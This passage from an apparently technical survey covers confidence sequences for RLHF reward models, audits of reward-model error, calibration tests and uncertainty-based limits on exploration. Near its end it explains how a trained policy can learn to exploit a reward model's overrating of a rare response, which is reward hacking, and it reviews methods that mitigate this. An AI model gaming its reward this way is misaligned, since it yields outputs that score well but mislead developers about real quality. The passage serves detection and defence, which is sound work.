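| Bayesian 95% interval | 0.95 to 1.04 | −0.9 to 1.9 |
| Likelihood-ratio set with $S = 10$ | 0.82 to 1.17 | −6.6 to 7.6 |
| Prior-to-posterior ratio | 0.91 to 1.08 | Any value |

Dividing by the prior removes its contribution to the Bayesian interval for $a$, which leaves no limit on a weight that the labels don't determine. A developer loses a reassuring finite range for that weight but can see that the data don't determine it.

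The prior still affects the width, as it did for the disagreement rate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas tried several priors for estimating how many of 1,000 balls in an urn are green, and they suggest a uniform prior for people who have no idea of the answer. The equivalent choice for reward weights is less obvious, because a uniform prior needs a limit like $S$.

The guarantee requires the exact posterior, which a Laplace head only approximates. In the earlier example, there were 20 unanimous labels on pairs that differ by one unit of a feature, and the prior standard deviation was 10. The exact ratio keeps every weight above about 1.5. Using the Laplace approximation's density instead of the exact one gives a set from −5.1 to 18.9. If the true weight is 20, people will choose the response with more of the feature practically every time. Twenty unanimous labels are then almost certain, so the set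 will almost certainly miss the true weight, even though the guarantee promised at most a 5% chance of a miss. Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, note that making Laplace's method rigorous is hard without further assumptions.

They also prove that the confidence set remains valid when the posterior is only approximated. The exact posterior matters only because it supplies the *evidence*, the probability that the Bayesian gave to all the labels. Approximate methods can calculate the evidence lower bound, a number guaranteed not to exceed the logarithm of the evidence. Using this bound in place of the log evidence can only enlarge the confidence set, so a poor approximation makes the set wider but doesn't invalidate it.

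For a Bayesian head this gives a simple formula. One comparison adds at most $\tfrac14 zz^\top$ to the curvature of the loss, whatever the weights are. With prior variance $1/\lambda$ and $\hat\theta_\lambda$ the posterior's peak, the set consists of all $\theta$ whose total loss exceeds that of $\hat\theta_\lambda$ by at most

$$\log\frac1\delta + \frac12\log\det\Big(I + \frac{1}{4\lambda}\sum_i z_iz_i^\top\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat\theta_\lambda\|^2 .$$

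The determinant measures the *effective dimension* of the data, which can be far smaller than the number of features. If all 100,000 comparisons are of the same pair, they cover a single direction. With $\lambda = 20$, the slack is then about 10 nats instead of the 32,300 from the general formula. The interval for that pair runs from 0.97 to 1.03.

Real comparisons cover many directions. If they cover all 4,096 equally, the slack is about 2,600 nats, a twelfth of what the general formula gives. Even so, the interval for a typical new pair would be about ±33, which is wider than the ±20 that the limit $S = 10$ guarantees without any labels. With 26 million comparisons, as many as in the largest reward-model training set mentioned so far, the interval would be about ±4.5.

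The interval is wide mainly because it covers every possible pair at once. Making it valid at all times adds little. In the 100,000-comparison case, the interval extends 73 standard deviations on either side, while a classical 95% region for all 4,096 weights, valid only at one planned sample size, would extend 65. Developers who care about one pair, or one average, get a wider interval because it also covers thousands of directions they may never need.

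### The assumptions behind the set

All these sets assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. When it isn't, no $\theta^*$ exists for them to cover. For the two proofs with identical features, the interval is exactly zero at any confidence level, as it was for the Bayesian head.

Sometimes the data reveal the problem. The earlier reward model has a single weight for length, but suppose people like longer answers only up to 300 words. In the first 10,000 comparisons, all between short answers, the longer answer wins 73% of the time, and the interval for the weight is 0.87 to 1.12. The policy then starts writing very long answers, and the shorter answer wins 73% of the next 10,000 comparisons. The interval based on all 20,000 labels is −0.08 to 0.08. If the assumptions held, the two intervals would overlap with 95% probability. They don't, so a developer who keeps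 the old intervals gets a warning that the assumptions may be wrong.

With 4,096 features, the confidence set would be too loose to be useful or to show that its assumptions are false, so the same contradiction would go unnoticed. After all 20,000 labels, the old weight's total loss is about 2,400 nats above the best fit, well within the slack of about 25,700 nats for that many comparisons.

Kirschner and colleagues show that even when no model in the class is correct, the confidence set still covers the closest approximation to the truth if the class is convex. A class is convex if any blend of two models' predictions also belongs to it. Logistic models with fixed features don't form a convex class, because the average of two logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve.

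The Bradley–Terry formula can also be wrong. With the earlier 10% of accidental clicks, a pair with a true reward difference of 3 produces 86% agreement instead of 95%. Applying the formula to 86% gives a difference of 1.8.

The limit $S$ is the least troublesome assumption. If it is too low, the set may exclude the truth, but a generous guess adds little slack. Doubling $S$ in the 4,096-feature example adds about 2,800 nats to the slack, or 9%.

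### When training changes the features

Continual training usually updates the whole reward model, so the features change from round to round. A confidence set for the old weights describes a layer that no longer exists. Recomputing the set by running all the old comparisons through the new features is a problem because those features were already trained on the labels from those comparisons.

As an extreme case, suppose people pick responses by coin flip in 1,000 comparisons, and the network memorises the results in a new feature that is one unit higher for each chosen response than for the rejected one. A large weight on this feature fits the old labels almost perfectly. A weight of zero has a loss of 693 nats, far above the slack of about 14, so the set excludes it. The developer would conclude with "95% confidence" that people have strong preferences, when they have none.

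Freezing the features prevents this, but the guarantee then depends on the frozen features being good enough, which becomes less plausible as the policy learns new behaviour.

Another repair is to start a fresh confidence sequence each round. Developers fix the round's features first and then use only labels that arrive afterwards. Dividing the 5% error level among the rounds, with the same shrinking shares as before, adds less than 5 nats to the total slack in the tenth round. Discarding the old labels has a much larger effect. With 10,000 new labels per round and 4,096 features, the general formula gives a slack of 2.3 nats per label. All-zero weights, which are equivalent to coin flipping, have a loss of only 0.69 nats per label, so the set would contain them even if people were unanimous about every pair.

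Fresh starts are practical with a small head. With 8 features, the slack for 100,000 comparisons totals 116 nats. But assuming that the reward is exactly a weighted sum of 8 features is much stronger than assuming it is a weighted sum of 4,096, so the narrow interval may well surround the wrong value.

Kernel methods instead replace the weighted sum with a flexible function that gives similar rewards to similar responses, and their confidence sequences widen as the effective dimension grows. Kirschner and colleagues give such a confidence sequence for numerical ratings with Gaussian noise. For comparisons, Lee, Yun and Jun leave the extension to kernels open, because their proof uses a uniform distribution over the weights, and no such distribution exists in infinitely many dimensions. A kernel on the network's features would also still treat the two proofs as the same response.

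The most promising repair changes what the set compares against. So far, the standard has been the best fit in hindsight. Kirschner and colleagues show that developers can instead add up the losses of predictions that each used only earlier labels. The argument extends to a whole network retrained every round, because a tester may bet with any probabilities fixed before the label arrives. If $q_i$ is the probability that the network gave to label $i$ in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true reward function $r^*$ satisfies

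$$\mathcal{L}_t(r^*) \le \log\frac1\delta + \sum_{i=1}^t -\log q_i \qquad \text{for every } t.$$

This inequality doesn't involve features, so developers can rerun all the old comparisons with the newest features and keep every list of weights whose loss is below the threshold. The set covers the true reward as long as that reward is a weighted sum of those features. In the coin-flip case, the network couldn't predict the labels in advance, so its recorded losses add up to about 693 nats or more. The threshold is 3 nats higher, so a weight of zero stays in the set.

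The width now depends on how well the network predicts. If its predictions, made before seeing each label, have an average log loss of 0.58 nats over 100,000 labels, and the best weights in hindsight average 0.55, the slack is about 3,000 nats. Outside language modelling, *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) already uses ensembles and diffusion models in this role, to set the threshold for confidence sets of medical images.

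This fixes the statistical problem with retraining but gives developers no information about unlabelled pairs. If developers allow every possible reward function, the inequality holds without any assumption about features, but the functions that satisfy it can assign any value to an unlabelled pair. To generalize from labelled pairs to new ones, developers have to assume something about how rewards vary between responses.

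### One reward function for many people

The sets also assume that everyone labels according to the same reward function, and that it doesn't change. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common way to relax the first assumption, in which labeller $j$ has a reliability $b_j$ and prefers the first response with probability $\sigma\big(b_j\,(r_1 - r_2)\big)$. A high $b_j$ means the labeller's choices follow the rewards closely.

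Ignoring variation in labeller reliability distorts the reward scale. Suppose half the labellers have a reliability of 3 and the other half 0.3. When the true reward difference is 1, the first response wins 76% of the time, which the ordinary formula converts to a difference of 1.2. When the true difference is 3, it wins 86% of the time, which the formula converts to 1.8. The estimate therefore grows by only half when the true difference triples. If the developer hires a more careful team in round five, every estimated difference grows even though nobody's preferences have changed.

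A confidence sequence can allow for this if the model includes the labellers, because the betting argument works for any correct formula for the next label. But the extra parameters add slack. Some personalised reward models give each trait of a labeller, such as age or expertise, its own effect on every feature. With ten traits and 4,096 features, such a model has 40,960 weights, and the general formula gives a slack of 2.3 nats per comparison even with 100,000 comparisons. These models usually restrict the weights to a few shared patterns, which reduces the number of free parameters.

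Before choosing a model, developers also have to decide whose reward they want to estimate. Liu, Shi and Sun list an average over people, a separate reward for each group, a personal reward and a compromise that is robust to disagreement. A confidence sequence for one of these rewards isn't guaranteed to cover the others.

Fixed-sample methods handle varied labellers much more easily. The interval that Liu, Lu and Sun derived for a single reward difference lets a labeller's reliability depend on background information about them. It covers one pair chosen in advance, so it doesn't have to cover every direction, but it requires independent draws, which a training loop doesn't provide. The likelihood-ratio sets work in a training loop but assume a single reward function, so neither approach solves the problem that Liu, Shi and Sun call largely open.

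## Confidence sequences for a reward model's average error

The reward model's average error on the current policy's outputs is much easier to estimate than the whole reward function, because it is a single number. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons were too few to rule out that people had no preferences at all, but 1,000 labels on randomly chosen pairs were enough to narrow a disagreement rate to between 15.7% and 24.8%.

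Average error is an easier target because the method treats the reward model as a black box. Each check records only whether a person's choice matched the reward model's, regardless of what network produced the scores. The guarantee therefore doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, a reward that is a weighted sum of features, or features that stay the same from round to round. It does require the reward model to make each prediction before it is trained on the label.

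A disagreement rate includes disagreement among people. If 70% of people prefer the first response in a pair, even a perfect reward model will contradict 30% of the labels. Developers who want to know how far the model's stated probability $\hat p$ is from the true share $p$ can ask two people independently. With their labels $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ coded as 1 or 0,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_1-\hat p)(Y_2-\hat p)\big] = (p-\hat p)^2.$$

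Suppose a reward model assigns an 80% chance that a person will prefer the first response, and the true chance is 70%. Multiplying the model's errors on two people's independent labels gives 0.04 when both choose the first response, −0.16 when they split and 0.64 when both choose the second. These outcomes have probabilities of 49%, 42% and 9%, so the average product is 0.01, the square of the model's 10-point error. The labellers' noise cancels out on average, but every pair needs two labels.

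### Auditing with recorded probabilities

The simplest audit labels a random sample of the policy's outputs. Developers may prefer to check suspicious outputs more often, and they can do so if they keep a record of the probabilities:

1. The policy produces a pair of responses, and the reward model picks one.
2. The audit software sets a probability $a_t > 0$ of requesting a label. It may use the pair itself and all earlier labels, but not this pair's label.
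3. A random draw decides whether to request the label. Let $A_t$ be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise.
4. If $A_t = 1$, a person labels the pair. Let $X_t$ be 1 if the person disagrees with the reward model and 0 otherwise.
5. The software records the weighted error $A_tX_t/a_t$.

The weighted error is $X_t/a_t$ with probability $a_t$ and zero otherwise, so its expected value is $X_t$.

Suppose an ensemble disputes 1,000 of 6,000 pairs. The reward model is wrong on 40% of the disputed pairs and 10% of the rest, or 15% overall. Developers audit each disputed pair with probability 30% and each of the rest with probability 6%, or 10% on average. They can expect 300 labels from each group, with 120 errors among the disputed pairs and 30 among the others. The raw error rate in the audit is 25%. Dividing each group's errors by its audit probability gives a total of $120/0.3 + 30/0.06 = 900$ errors,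 which is 15% of 6,000.

To get a confidence sequence, a tester bets against every candidate value $\mu$ of the average error, as in the earlier betting games. Each output multiplies the tester's wealth by

$$1 + \lambda_t\,\frac{A_t}{a_t}\,(X_t-\mu).$$

If the true average is $\mu$, this multiplier averages 1. An unaudited output leaves wealth unchanged, and an audited agreement multiplies it by $1-\lambda_t\mu/a_t$. $\lambda_t$ can't exceed the lowest allowed audit probability divided by $\mu$, or wealth could go negative. The tester also has to choose $\lambda_t$ before seeing the pair. Otherwise they could bet more on suspicious pairs than on the rest, and the test would no longer apply to the plain average.

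This is *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data collected under one decision rule to estimate how another would have performed. Here the data come from a rule that audits a tenth of cases, and we want to estimate the result of auditing all of them. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) builds confidence sequences for such problems from bets on the weighted outcomes, and adds a second bet on the weights themselves, which should average 1.

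The second bet matters because a tester who bets only on the weighted errors treats every unaudited output like an agreement. At a uniform 10% audit rate, rejecting a claimed disagreement rate of 20% when the true rate is 35% takes about 64 labels with that bet alone and 49 with the multiplier above, which combines the two bets.

Karampatziakis and colleagues assumed that the rule for collecting data stays fixed. Waudby-Smith and colleagues proved that the rule may change in response to past data, as long as every choice that matters keeps a positive probability. This condition excludes rules that always take the top-ranked option, such as the one Asghari and colleagues used to choose pairs. Developers can't use labels from pairs chosen that way to estimate the average error over all pairs unless they also audit some pairs at random.

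### Filling the gaps with predictions

At a 10% audit rate, nine outputs in ten have no label. For these, developers can use predictions, such as another language model's guess at whether a person would disagree with the reward model. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) shows how to do this without assuming these predictions are accurate.

Let $e_t(X_t)$ be the multiplier from any valid bet on the label, and let $g_t$ be the prediction. The prediction-powered multiplier is

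$$e_t(g_t) + \frac{A_t}{a_t}\big[e_t(X_t) - e_t(g_t)\big].$$

The prediction is used for every output, and a correction is added for audited ones. The correction is weighted to make up for the outputs that nobody audited, so the expected value equals that of $e_t(X_t)$, however bad the prediction is. Csillag and colleagues prove that the running product is an e-process whenever the original bets give one. Developers can keep improving the predictor and the audit rule as labels arrive, without setting aside training data.

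The correction can be large and negative, which limits the bets. Suppose $e_t$ always lies between $e_{\min}$ and $e_{\max}$. In the worst case the prediction gives $e_{\max}$ and the audit then finds $e_{\min}$, so the multiplier is $e_{\max} - (e_{\max}-e_{\min})/a_t$. It is nonnegative only if

$$a_t \ge 1 - \frac{e_{\min}}{e_{\max}}.$$

At a 10% audit rate, the worst multiplier must therefore be at least 90% of the best one. In the game against a 20% disagreement rate, a stake of $f$ gives multipliers of $1-f$ and $1+4f$. This limits the stake to at most 2.2%, compared with the best stake of 18.75% without predictions when the true rate was 35%.

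Suppose the stake is 2% ($\lambda = 0.1$) and the true disagreement rate is 35%. Suppose also that the predictor gives 40% of outputs an 80% chance of disagreement and the other 60% a 5% chance, and that these chances are right.

| Output | Share of outputs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Not audited, prediction 80% | 36% | 1.060 |
| Not audited, prediction 5% | 54% | 0.985 |
| Audited, prediction 80%, person disagrees | 3.2% | 1.260 |
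| Audited, prediction 80%, person agrees | 0.8% | 0.260 |
| Audited, prediction 5%, person disagrees | 0.3% | 1.935 |
| Audited, prediction 5%, person agrees | 5.7% | 0.935 |

Wealth typically reaches 20 after about 395 outputs, of which about 40 have labels, compared with 49 labels without predictions. The predictor helps more with narrow confidence sequences, which need only small stakes anyway, and would save about half the labels there.

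Now suppose the true rate is 20%, but the predictor still averages 35%. Unaudited outputs multiply wealth by 1.015 on average, which looks like growing evidence against a true claim. Audited outputs multiply it by 0.865 on average, which offsets the growth from the wrong predictions and makes the overall average exactly 1.

However, the test needs more labels when the predictor is poor. One that predicts 35% for every output gives no information about which outputs are wrong, and at the same stake the test needs about 63 labels. Even with a perfect predictor, the test needs at least about 20, because the cap on stakes limits how fast wealth grows. Lowering the audit rate to 0.5% tightens the cap in proportion, so the minimum is still about 20 labels, drawn from about 4,000 outputs.

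Waudby-Smith and colleagues compromise by truncating the prediction when its weight is large. Less truncation uses the predictor better and gives narrower intervals in the long run, but it restricts the stakes and widens the intervals early on.

Csillag and colleagues applied their method to a problem much like monitoring a reward model. A classifier predicted forest types from satellite data, and they tested whether its error rate stayed within a set tolerance of its validation error. Only about 0.5% of cases had labels, so a second model predicted whether each classification was wrong. When the researchers gradually corrupted the labels to imitate drift, the prediction-powered test detected the rise in error much sooner than a test on the labels alone. Treating the second model's predictions as real labels raised an alarm even earlier, before the error had exceeded the limit.

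### What the sequence covers when the policy changes

So far the policy and the reward model have stayed fixed. If $\mu_i$ is the average error at the time of output $i$, a confidence sequence for changing data can cover the *running average*

$$\bar\mu_t = \frac1t\sum_{i=1}^t \mu_i .$$

The ordinary betting sequence doesn't reliably cover the running average error. Each game tests one fixed value, and when the error changes, the wealth depends on the whole path of errors, not only on their average. In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the betting sequence was narrow while the true value stayed constant, but it missed the running average after the value changed abruptly.

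An *empirical Bernstein* confidence sequence replaces the betting sequence. It is based on the sum of the weighted outcomes minus $t$ times the candidate average, so only the average matters. Its width adapts to how much the outcomes have varied around predictions made from earlier data. The betting sequence is narrower when the error is constant.

Developers also have to stop reporting the overlap of all earlier sets, which was safe for a fixed target. Suppose the disagreement rate is 10% for the first thousand labels and 30% for the next thousand. After the first thousand, the sequence will correctly exclude 20%. By the end, the running average is 20%, but the overlap still excludes that value because an earlier set did.

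A correct interval for the running average error may still mislead. If the error is 10% in each of nine rounds and 40% in a tenth round of the same size, the running average is 13%, but the developer presumably wants to know that the error rose to 40%.

To estimate the current error, developers can freeze the policy and reward model in each round and start a new confidence sequence. With the shrinking error shares from earlier, round 10 gets an error level of 0.045%. If people then disagree with the reward model on 200 of 1,000 random pairs, the interval runs from 14.5% to 26.4%, which is only about a third wider than the interval for a single round at the 5% level. There is a 95% probability that every round's interval contains its true value. This approach is practical for one number, although it was useless for a reward function with 4,096 features.

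In a training loop, later errors depend on earlier labels because the reward model learns from them. Waudby-Smith and colleagues assume no such feedback when estimating what another decision rule would have achieved over the whole sequence. Without that assumption, their confidence sets still cover the average of the $\mu_i$, each conditional on what happened before it. This is the right quantity for an audit, since developers want to know how wrong the reward models they actually trained were.

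Off-policy methods can in principle also compare a new policy with the old one before deployment, which Karampatziakis and colleagues call *gated deployment*. But the weights in this comparison are ratios of the two policies' probabilities, which reached 300 million in the earlier example. Audit weights are much easier to manage because they never exceed 17 when the minimum audit probability is 6%.

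### Which outputs to audit

Labelling the outputs that look most uncertain can be worse than labelling at a fixed rate. Let $m$ be the chance that a person disagrees with the reward model on an output, given everything known before the audit, and let $\sigma = \sqrt{m(1-m)}$ be the standard deviation of that label. With ideal predictions, the variance per output is

$$\mathrm{Var}(m) + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sigma^2}{a}\right].$$

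For a given average audit rate, this is smallest when $a$ is proportional to $\sigma$, a classical result from survey sampling. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reduction compared with a uniform rate $\bar a$ is $\mathrm{Var}(\sigma)/\bar a$, as long as no audit probability reaches its limits. Varying the audit rate therefore gains little when all outputs are about equally unpredictable.

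In the example with 6,000 pairs, $\sigma$ is 0.49 for disputed pairs and 0.30 for the rest. The best audit probabilities are therefore about 15% and 9%, which reduce the variance by only 4%. The developers used 30% and 6%, which increase it by 20%. The pairs on which the ensemble disagreed do contain four times as many errors, but the developers set the two probabilities too far apart.

Experiments show the same problem, with an adaptive labelling rule doing no better than a fixed rate. Gao, Hu and colleagues simulated 10,000 items with three imperfect AI judges and counted the human labels needed for a confidence sequence 0.1 wide. Uniform auditing with prediction-powered bets, which labels at a fixed rate, needed 880. The rule in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026), which adjusts the labelling probability with an online-learning algorithm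 under a budget, needed 1,121. When an ordinary interval was computed once, at a planned end, with a 20% labelling budget, the two approaches gave equally wide intervals.

Gao, Hu and colleagues needed only 620 labels with their own method, which uses past audits to estimate $\sigma$ for each item and chooses which items to audit from those estimates. It also learns how to combine the predictions with the labels for the least variance, and this seems to matter more than the choice of items. With the rest of the method unchanged, the learned audit rule needed about 10% fewer labels than uniform auditing at a width of 0.06. Auditing where the judges were undecided did about as well as uniform auditing. Auditing where they disagreed did markedly worse, perhaps because judges disagree about items on which people's answers are easy to predict.

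They also measured how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro, acting as a judge, agreed with people on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. It agreed about 62% of the time. Estimating this rate with an interval 0.1 wide took about 870 human labels, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. Coverage stayed above 95%, including in simulations where all the judges failed on the same items. The theory assumes error-free labels and a stable population, so a training loop would need to restart the estimate each round.

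*CELEUS* (2026) handles a fixed pool of items, which suits a round of training if developers generate the outputs first and then audit them. At each step, it combines the known results for checked items with a small model's predictions for the rest. It then corrects the predictions using one newly checked item, weighted by its selection probability. On three question sets with known answers, its confidence sequence reached a width of 0.05 with 54–62% fewer checked items than ordinary betting with uniform sampling. A version with neither predictions nor guided selection saved 37–46%, so choosing items well accounts for only part of the full saving.

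The experiments also suggest that informal adaptivity can make intervals unreliable. Cer-Eval, an earlier method, uses the same data to group the items and compute its intervals. In a synthetic test, its 95% interval missed the true value 16% of the time when the evaluation stopped at the target width, compared with 2% for *CELEUS*.

### Testing the reward model's stated probabilities

The same kind of bet can test whether a reward model's preference probabilities are right. Suppose the model gives probability $\hat p$ that a person will prefer the first response, while a tester believes the probability is $q$. The tester multiplies their wealth by $q/\hat p$ if the person chooses the first response and by $(1-q)/(1-\hat p)$ otherwise. These are likelihood ratios, as in the earlier betting game, so the average multiplier is 1 if $\hat p$ is right. If the model always gives 80% and the true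 probability is 70%, a tester who uses $q = 0.7$ needs about 106 labels to reach a wealth of 20.

The claim under test is that every stated probability is right. As with the earlier claim about every topic, the tester can therefore choose pairs freely, even from different policies, but a rejection gives no information about the average error.

These bets can reveal errors that a calibration score misses, as in the earlier example where a reward model assigned 50% to every pair but the true probability was always 90% or 10%. A tester who can tell the two groups apart and bets on 90% or 10% accordingly will typically reject the model's probabilities after about eight labels.

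*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applied sequential calibration tests to forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Calibration failed in distinct episodes, such as the financial crisis and the inflation surge after the pandemic. Tests on the full sample often missed these failures, partly because forecasts that are too low in one period and too high in another can look calibrated overall. A reward model that changes every round could produce the same pattern.

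Delayed outcomes complicate the method. Someone who forecasts inflation a year ahead every month makes eleven more forecasts before learning the first result, and the errors overlap. Multiplying all the e-values together is then invalid. Grob and colleagues instead keep twelve separate products, each built from forecasts twelve months apart, then average them and apply a stricter rule for rejection. Late human labels don't cause this problem if each is a fair draw given the pair, whatever the other labels turn out to be. They would if, for example, one labeller judged a whole batch in the same careless mood.

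### Rare failures and low averages

Developers who suspect a particular weakness can look for it directly instead of estimating the average. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim that a system meets a minimum score in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of cases. The auditor may pursue any subgroup that looks weak and stop at any time. However, labels collected this way can't be used to measure average performance.

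Zhou and colleagues tried this on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its answers matched people's 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor was given only the queries' embeddings, not their categories, and learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In a separate test on science questions with a planted weakness, an auditor given the location of the weakness could prove it with 15–25 labels. Less capable auditors often missed it and passed the system, so a pass is weak evidence unless the auditor is good at finding failures.

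Even this test does not cover subgroups smaller than 5%, and, as with the Welsh prompts earlier, a low average error is very weak evidence of accuracy on them. Suppose the reward model always overrates one kind of response that makes up 0.1% of the outputs. A round of 10,000 outputs would contain about ten such responses. At a 10% audit rate, there is a 35% chance that people see none of them. If they see one, it is a single error among about a thousand labels. A random audit needs about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of including at least one such response.

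Training can turn this small error into a large one. Suppose the reference policy produces these responses 0.1% of the time, and the reward model scores them one point above all the others, which all score the same. With the KL penalty at $\tau = 0.1$, one point multiplies their odds by about 22,000, so the optimal policy produces them 96% of the time. The next round's audit would show a very high error rate, but by then the policy would already have learned the exploit.

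## Using uncertainty to limit or direct exploration

Developers can act on a reward model's uncertainty at three points in a training round. While optimising the policy, they can replace an uncertain score with a lower bound. While collecting labels, they can use an upper bound to find responses that might be good, and ask people to judge them. Before replacing the old checkpoint, they can test whether the new one really is better.

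| Decision | Effect | Usual bound | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far to trust a high score | Restrains the policy | Score minus a tuned multiple of a spread | None |
| Which responses to label | Sends labels towards the unknown | Score plus a tuned multiple of a spread | None for neural networks, some for simplified models |
| Whether to replace the old checkpoint | Blocks unproven changes | An e-process or confidence sequence on new labels | Valid at any stopping time if the labels are fair draws |

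A guarantee matters more when developers use uncertainty to limit exploration than when they use it to choose which responses to label. If a lower bound is too high, the policy learns to write bad responses, whereas a wrong upper bound wastes some labels but doesn't make them incorrect.

### How the same uncertainty can raise or lower a reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an optimistic and a pessimistic rule from the usual KL-penalised objective. As before, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of a response with reward $r$ by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty. If $r$ is uncertain, with distribution $p$, an optimist can average this multiplier over $p$. That amounts to replacing the reward with

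$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{r/\tau}\big].$$

The exponential gives high possible rewards much more weight than low ones, so uncertainty raises the effective reward. A pessimist instead imagines an adversary who replaces $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, at a cost of $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)$. The adversary shifts probability towards low rewards, and the result is

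$$\tilde r_{\text{pess}} = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the two effective rewards are $\mu + \sigma^2/2\tau$ and $\mu - \sigma^2/2\tau$.

Suppose response A has a reward of exactly 1, while half of an ensemble's members score response B at 3 and the other half at −1. B's average is also 1, but its effective reward depends on the rule:

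| $\tau$ | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic, assuming a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | −0.3 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | −0.9 | −19 |

With $\tau = 1$, optimism multiplies B's odds against A by 3.8, and pessimism divides them by 3.8.

The pessimistic formula includes the three ensemble rules that Coste and colleagues tested. It approaches the mean score when $\tau$ is large and the lowest score when $\tau$ is small, and the normal version is their variance penalty with a coefficient of $1/2\tau$ instead of a tuned one. The derived coefficient still provides no coverage, because the derivation assumes that the ensemble's distribution of rewards is correct. The normal version can also be far too harsh. It gives B a score of −19, although no member scores B below −1. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend it for small ensembles, which have too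 few members to estimate the distribution's shape. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

The paper reports no experiments with trained models. Its only example is a hypothetical ensemble of ten, in which eight members score a suspect response high and two score it low.

The formula could do harm when applied to real ensembles unless developers first remove the arbitrary constants. In the earlier five-member ensemble, the raw scores had a variance of 10 for the helpful answer A and 9.7 for the evasive list C. With $\tau = 0.1$, the penalty is about 50 points for A and 48.5 for C, which gives the list an undeserved advantage of 1.5 points. Measuring both responses relative to B removes the constants, but the penalty on C is then less than 0.03 points because the members all make the same mistake about it.

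Developers can combine optimism and pessimism by applying them to different decisions. Asghari and colleagues, for example, used ensemble disagreement only to choose pairs for labelling, and trained the policy on a single point estimate. This arrangement can only explore responses that the policy already writes. A response with a probability of 0.1% has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 samples. Adding an optimistic bonus to the policy's objective makes the response more common. With $\tau = 0.1$, a bonus of 0.3 points multiplies its odds by 20 and raises its chance of appearing to about 27%. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a bonus of this kind, which is larger where past data are sparse. However, the policy then learns to write responses because their quality is uncertain, so developers may not want to release it to users.

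### Why the winning score is too high

A response can get the highest score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose the policy generates 16 equally good responses with a true reward of 0, and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the reward model overrates the top-scoring response by an average of $1.77 \times 0.3 \approx 0.53$, even though its errors average zero over all the responses.

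An ordinary 95% lower bound no longer holds 95% of the time after this selection, as in the earlier example with 100 equally good responses. The bound is the score minus $1.645 \times 0.3 \approx 0.49$, and the chance that it holds for the winner is only $0.95^{16}$, or 44%.

Bounds that hold for all responses at once also hold for the one selected. Dividing the 5% error budget among the 16 responses means subtracting 0.82 instead of 0.49. There is then at least a 95% chance that every bound is correct, including the winner's, whichever response wins. The extra margin grows slowly with the number of responses. With 1,000 responses, the winner is overrated by 0.97 on average, and the bounds need a margin of 1.17.

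This calculation requires a known number of responses and errors of a known size. A policy can search through practically unlimited responses, so we need bounds on the whole reward function. Confidence sequences can supply these bounds, but with thousands of features the bounds are too wide to be useful.

Selecting the highest-scoring response inflates its estimated reward most when the responses' true rewards are nearly tied, and less when they differ more. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 responses is overrated by only about 0.15.

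A lower bound changes which response is chosen only if some responses are more uncertain than others, because subtracting the same margin from every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 1 for one of the 16 equally good responses and 0.3 for the rest. The more uncertain response should be chosen 6% of the time (one in 16), but it gets the highest score about 30% of the time. Choosing by the 95% lower bound reduces this to about 5%, and choosing by the upper bound raises it to about 73%, which is useful when developers are selecting responses to label.

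In real data, drawing more samples can stop helping. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to generate multiple answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH500, and a reward model to pick one answer per problem. Accuracy was 71.4% with 32 samples per problem and 69.8% with 512. The drop is only eight problems, but sixteen times as much computation did not improve accuracy.

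### Restraining individual updates

In many current training methods, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and each response's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An error in the score is therefore most harmful when it flips the advantage's sign.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how far the reward model's last-layer weights would have to move to flip it. If response $j$ has advantage $A_j$ and features $\phi_j$, and $\bar\phi$ is the group's average feature vector, this distance is

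$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|\phi_j - \bar\phi\|}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of weight change to guard against and $\Delta_j$ is the response's distance to a sign flip. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.6, but one's features are 2 units from the average and the other's are 6. Their distances to a sign flip are 0.3 and 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the multipliers are 0.5 and −0.5, so training reinforces the typical response half as strongly as usual and makes the unusual one less likely.

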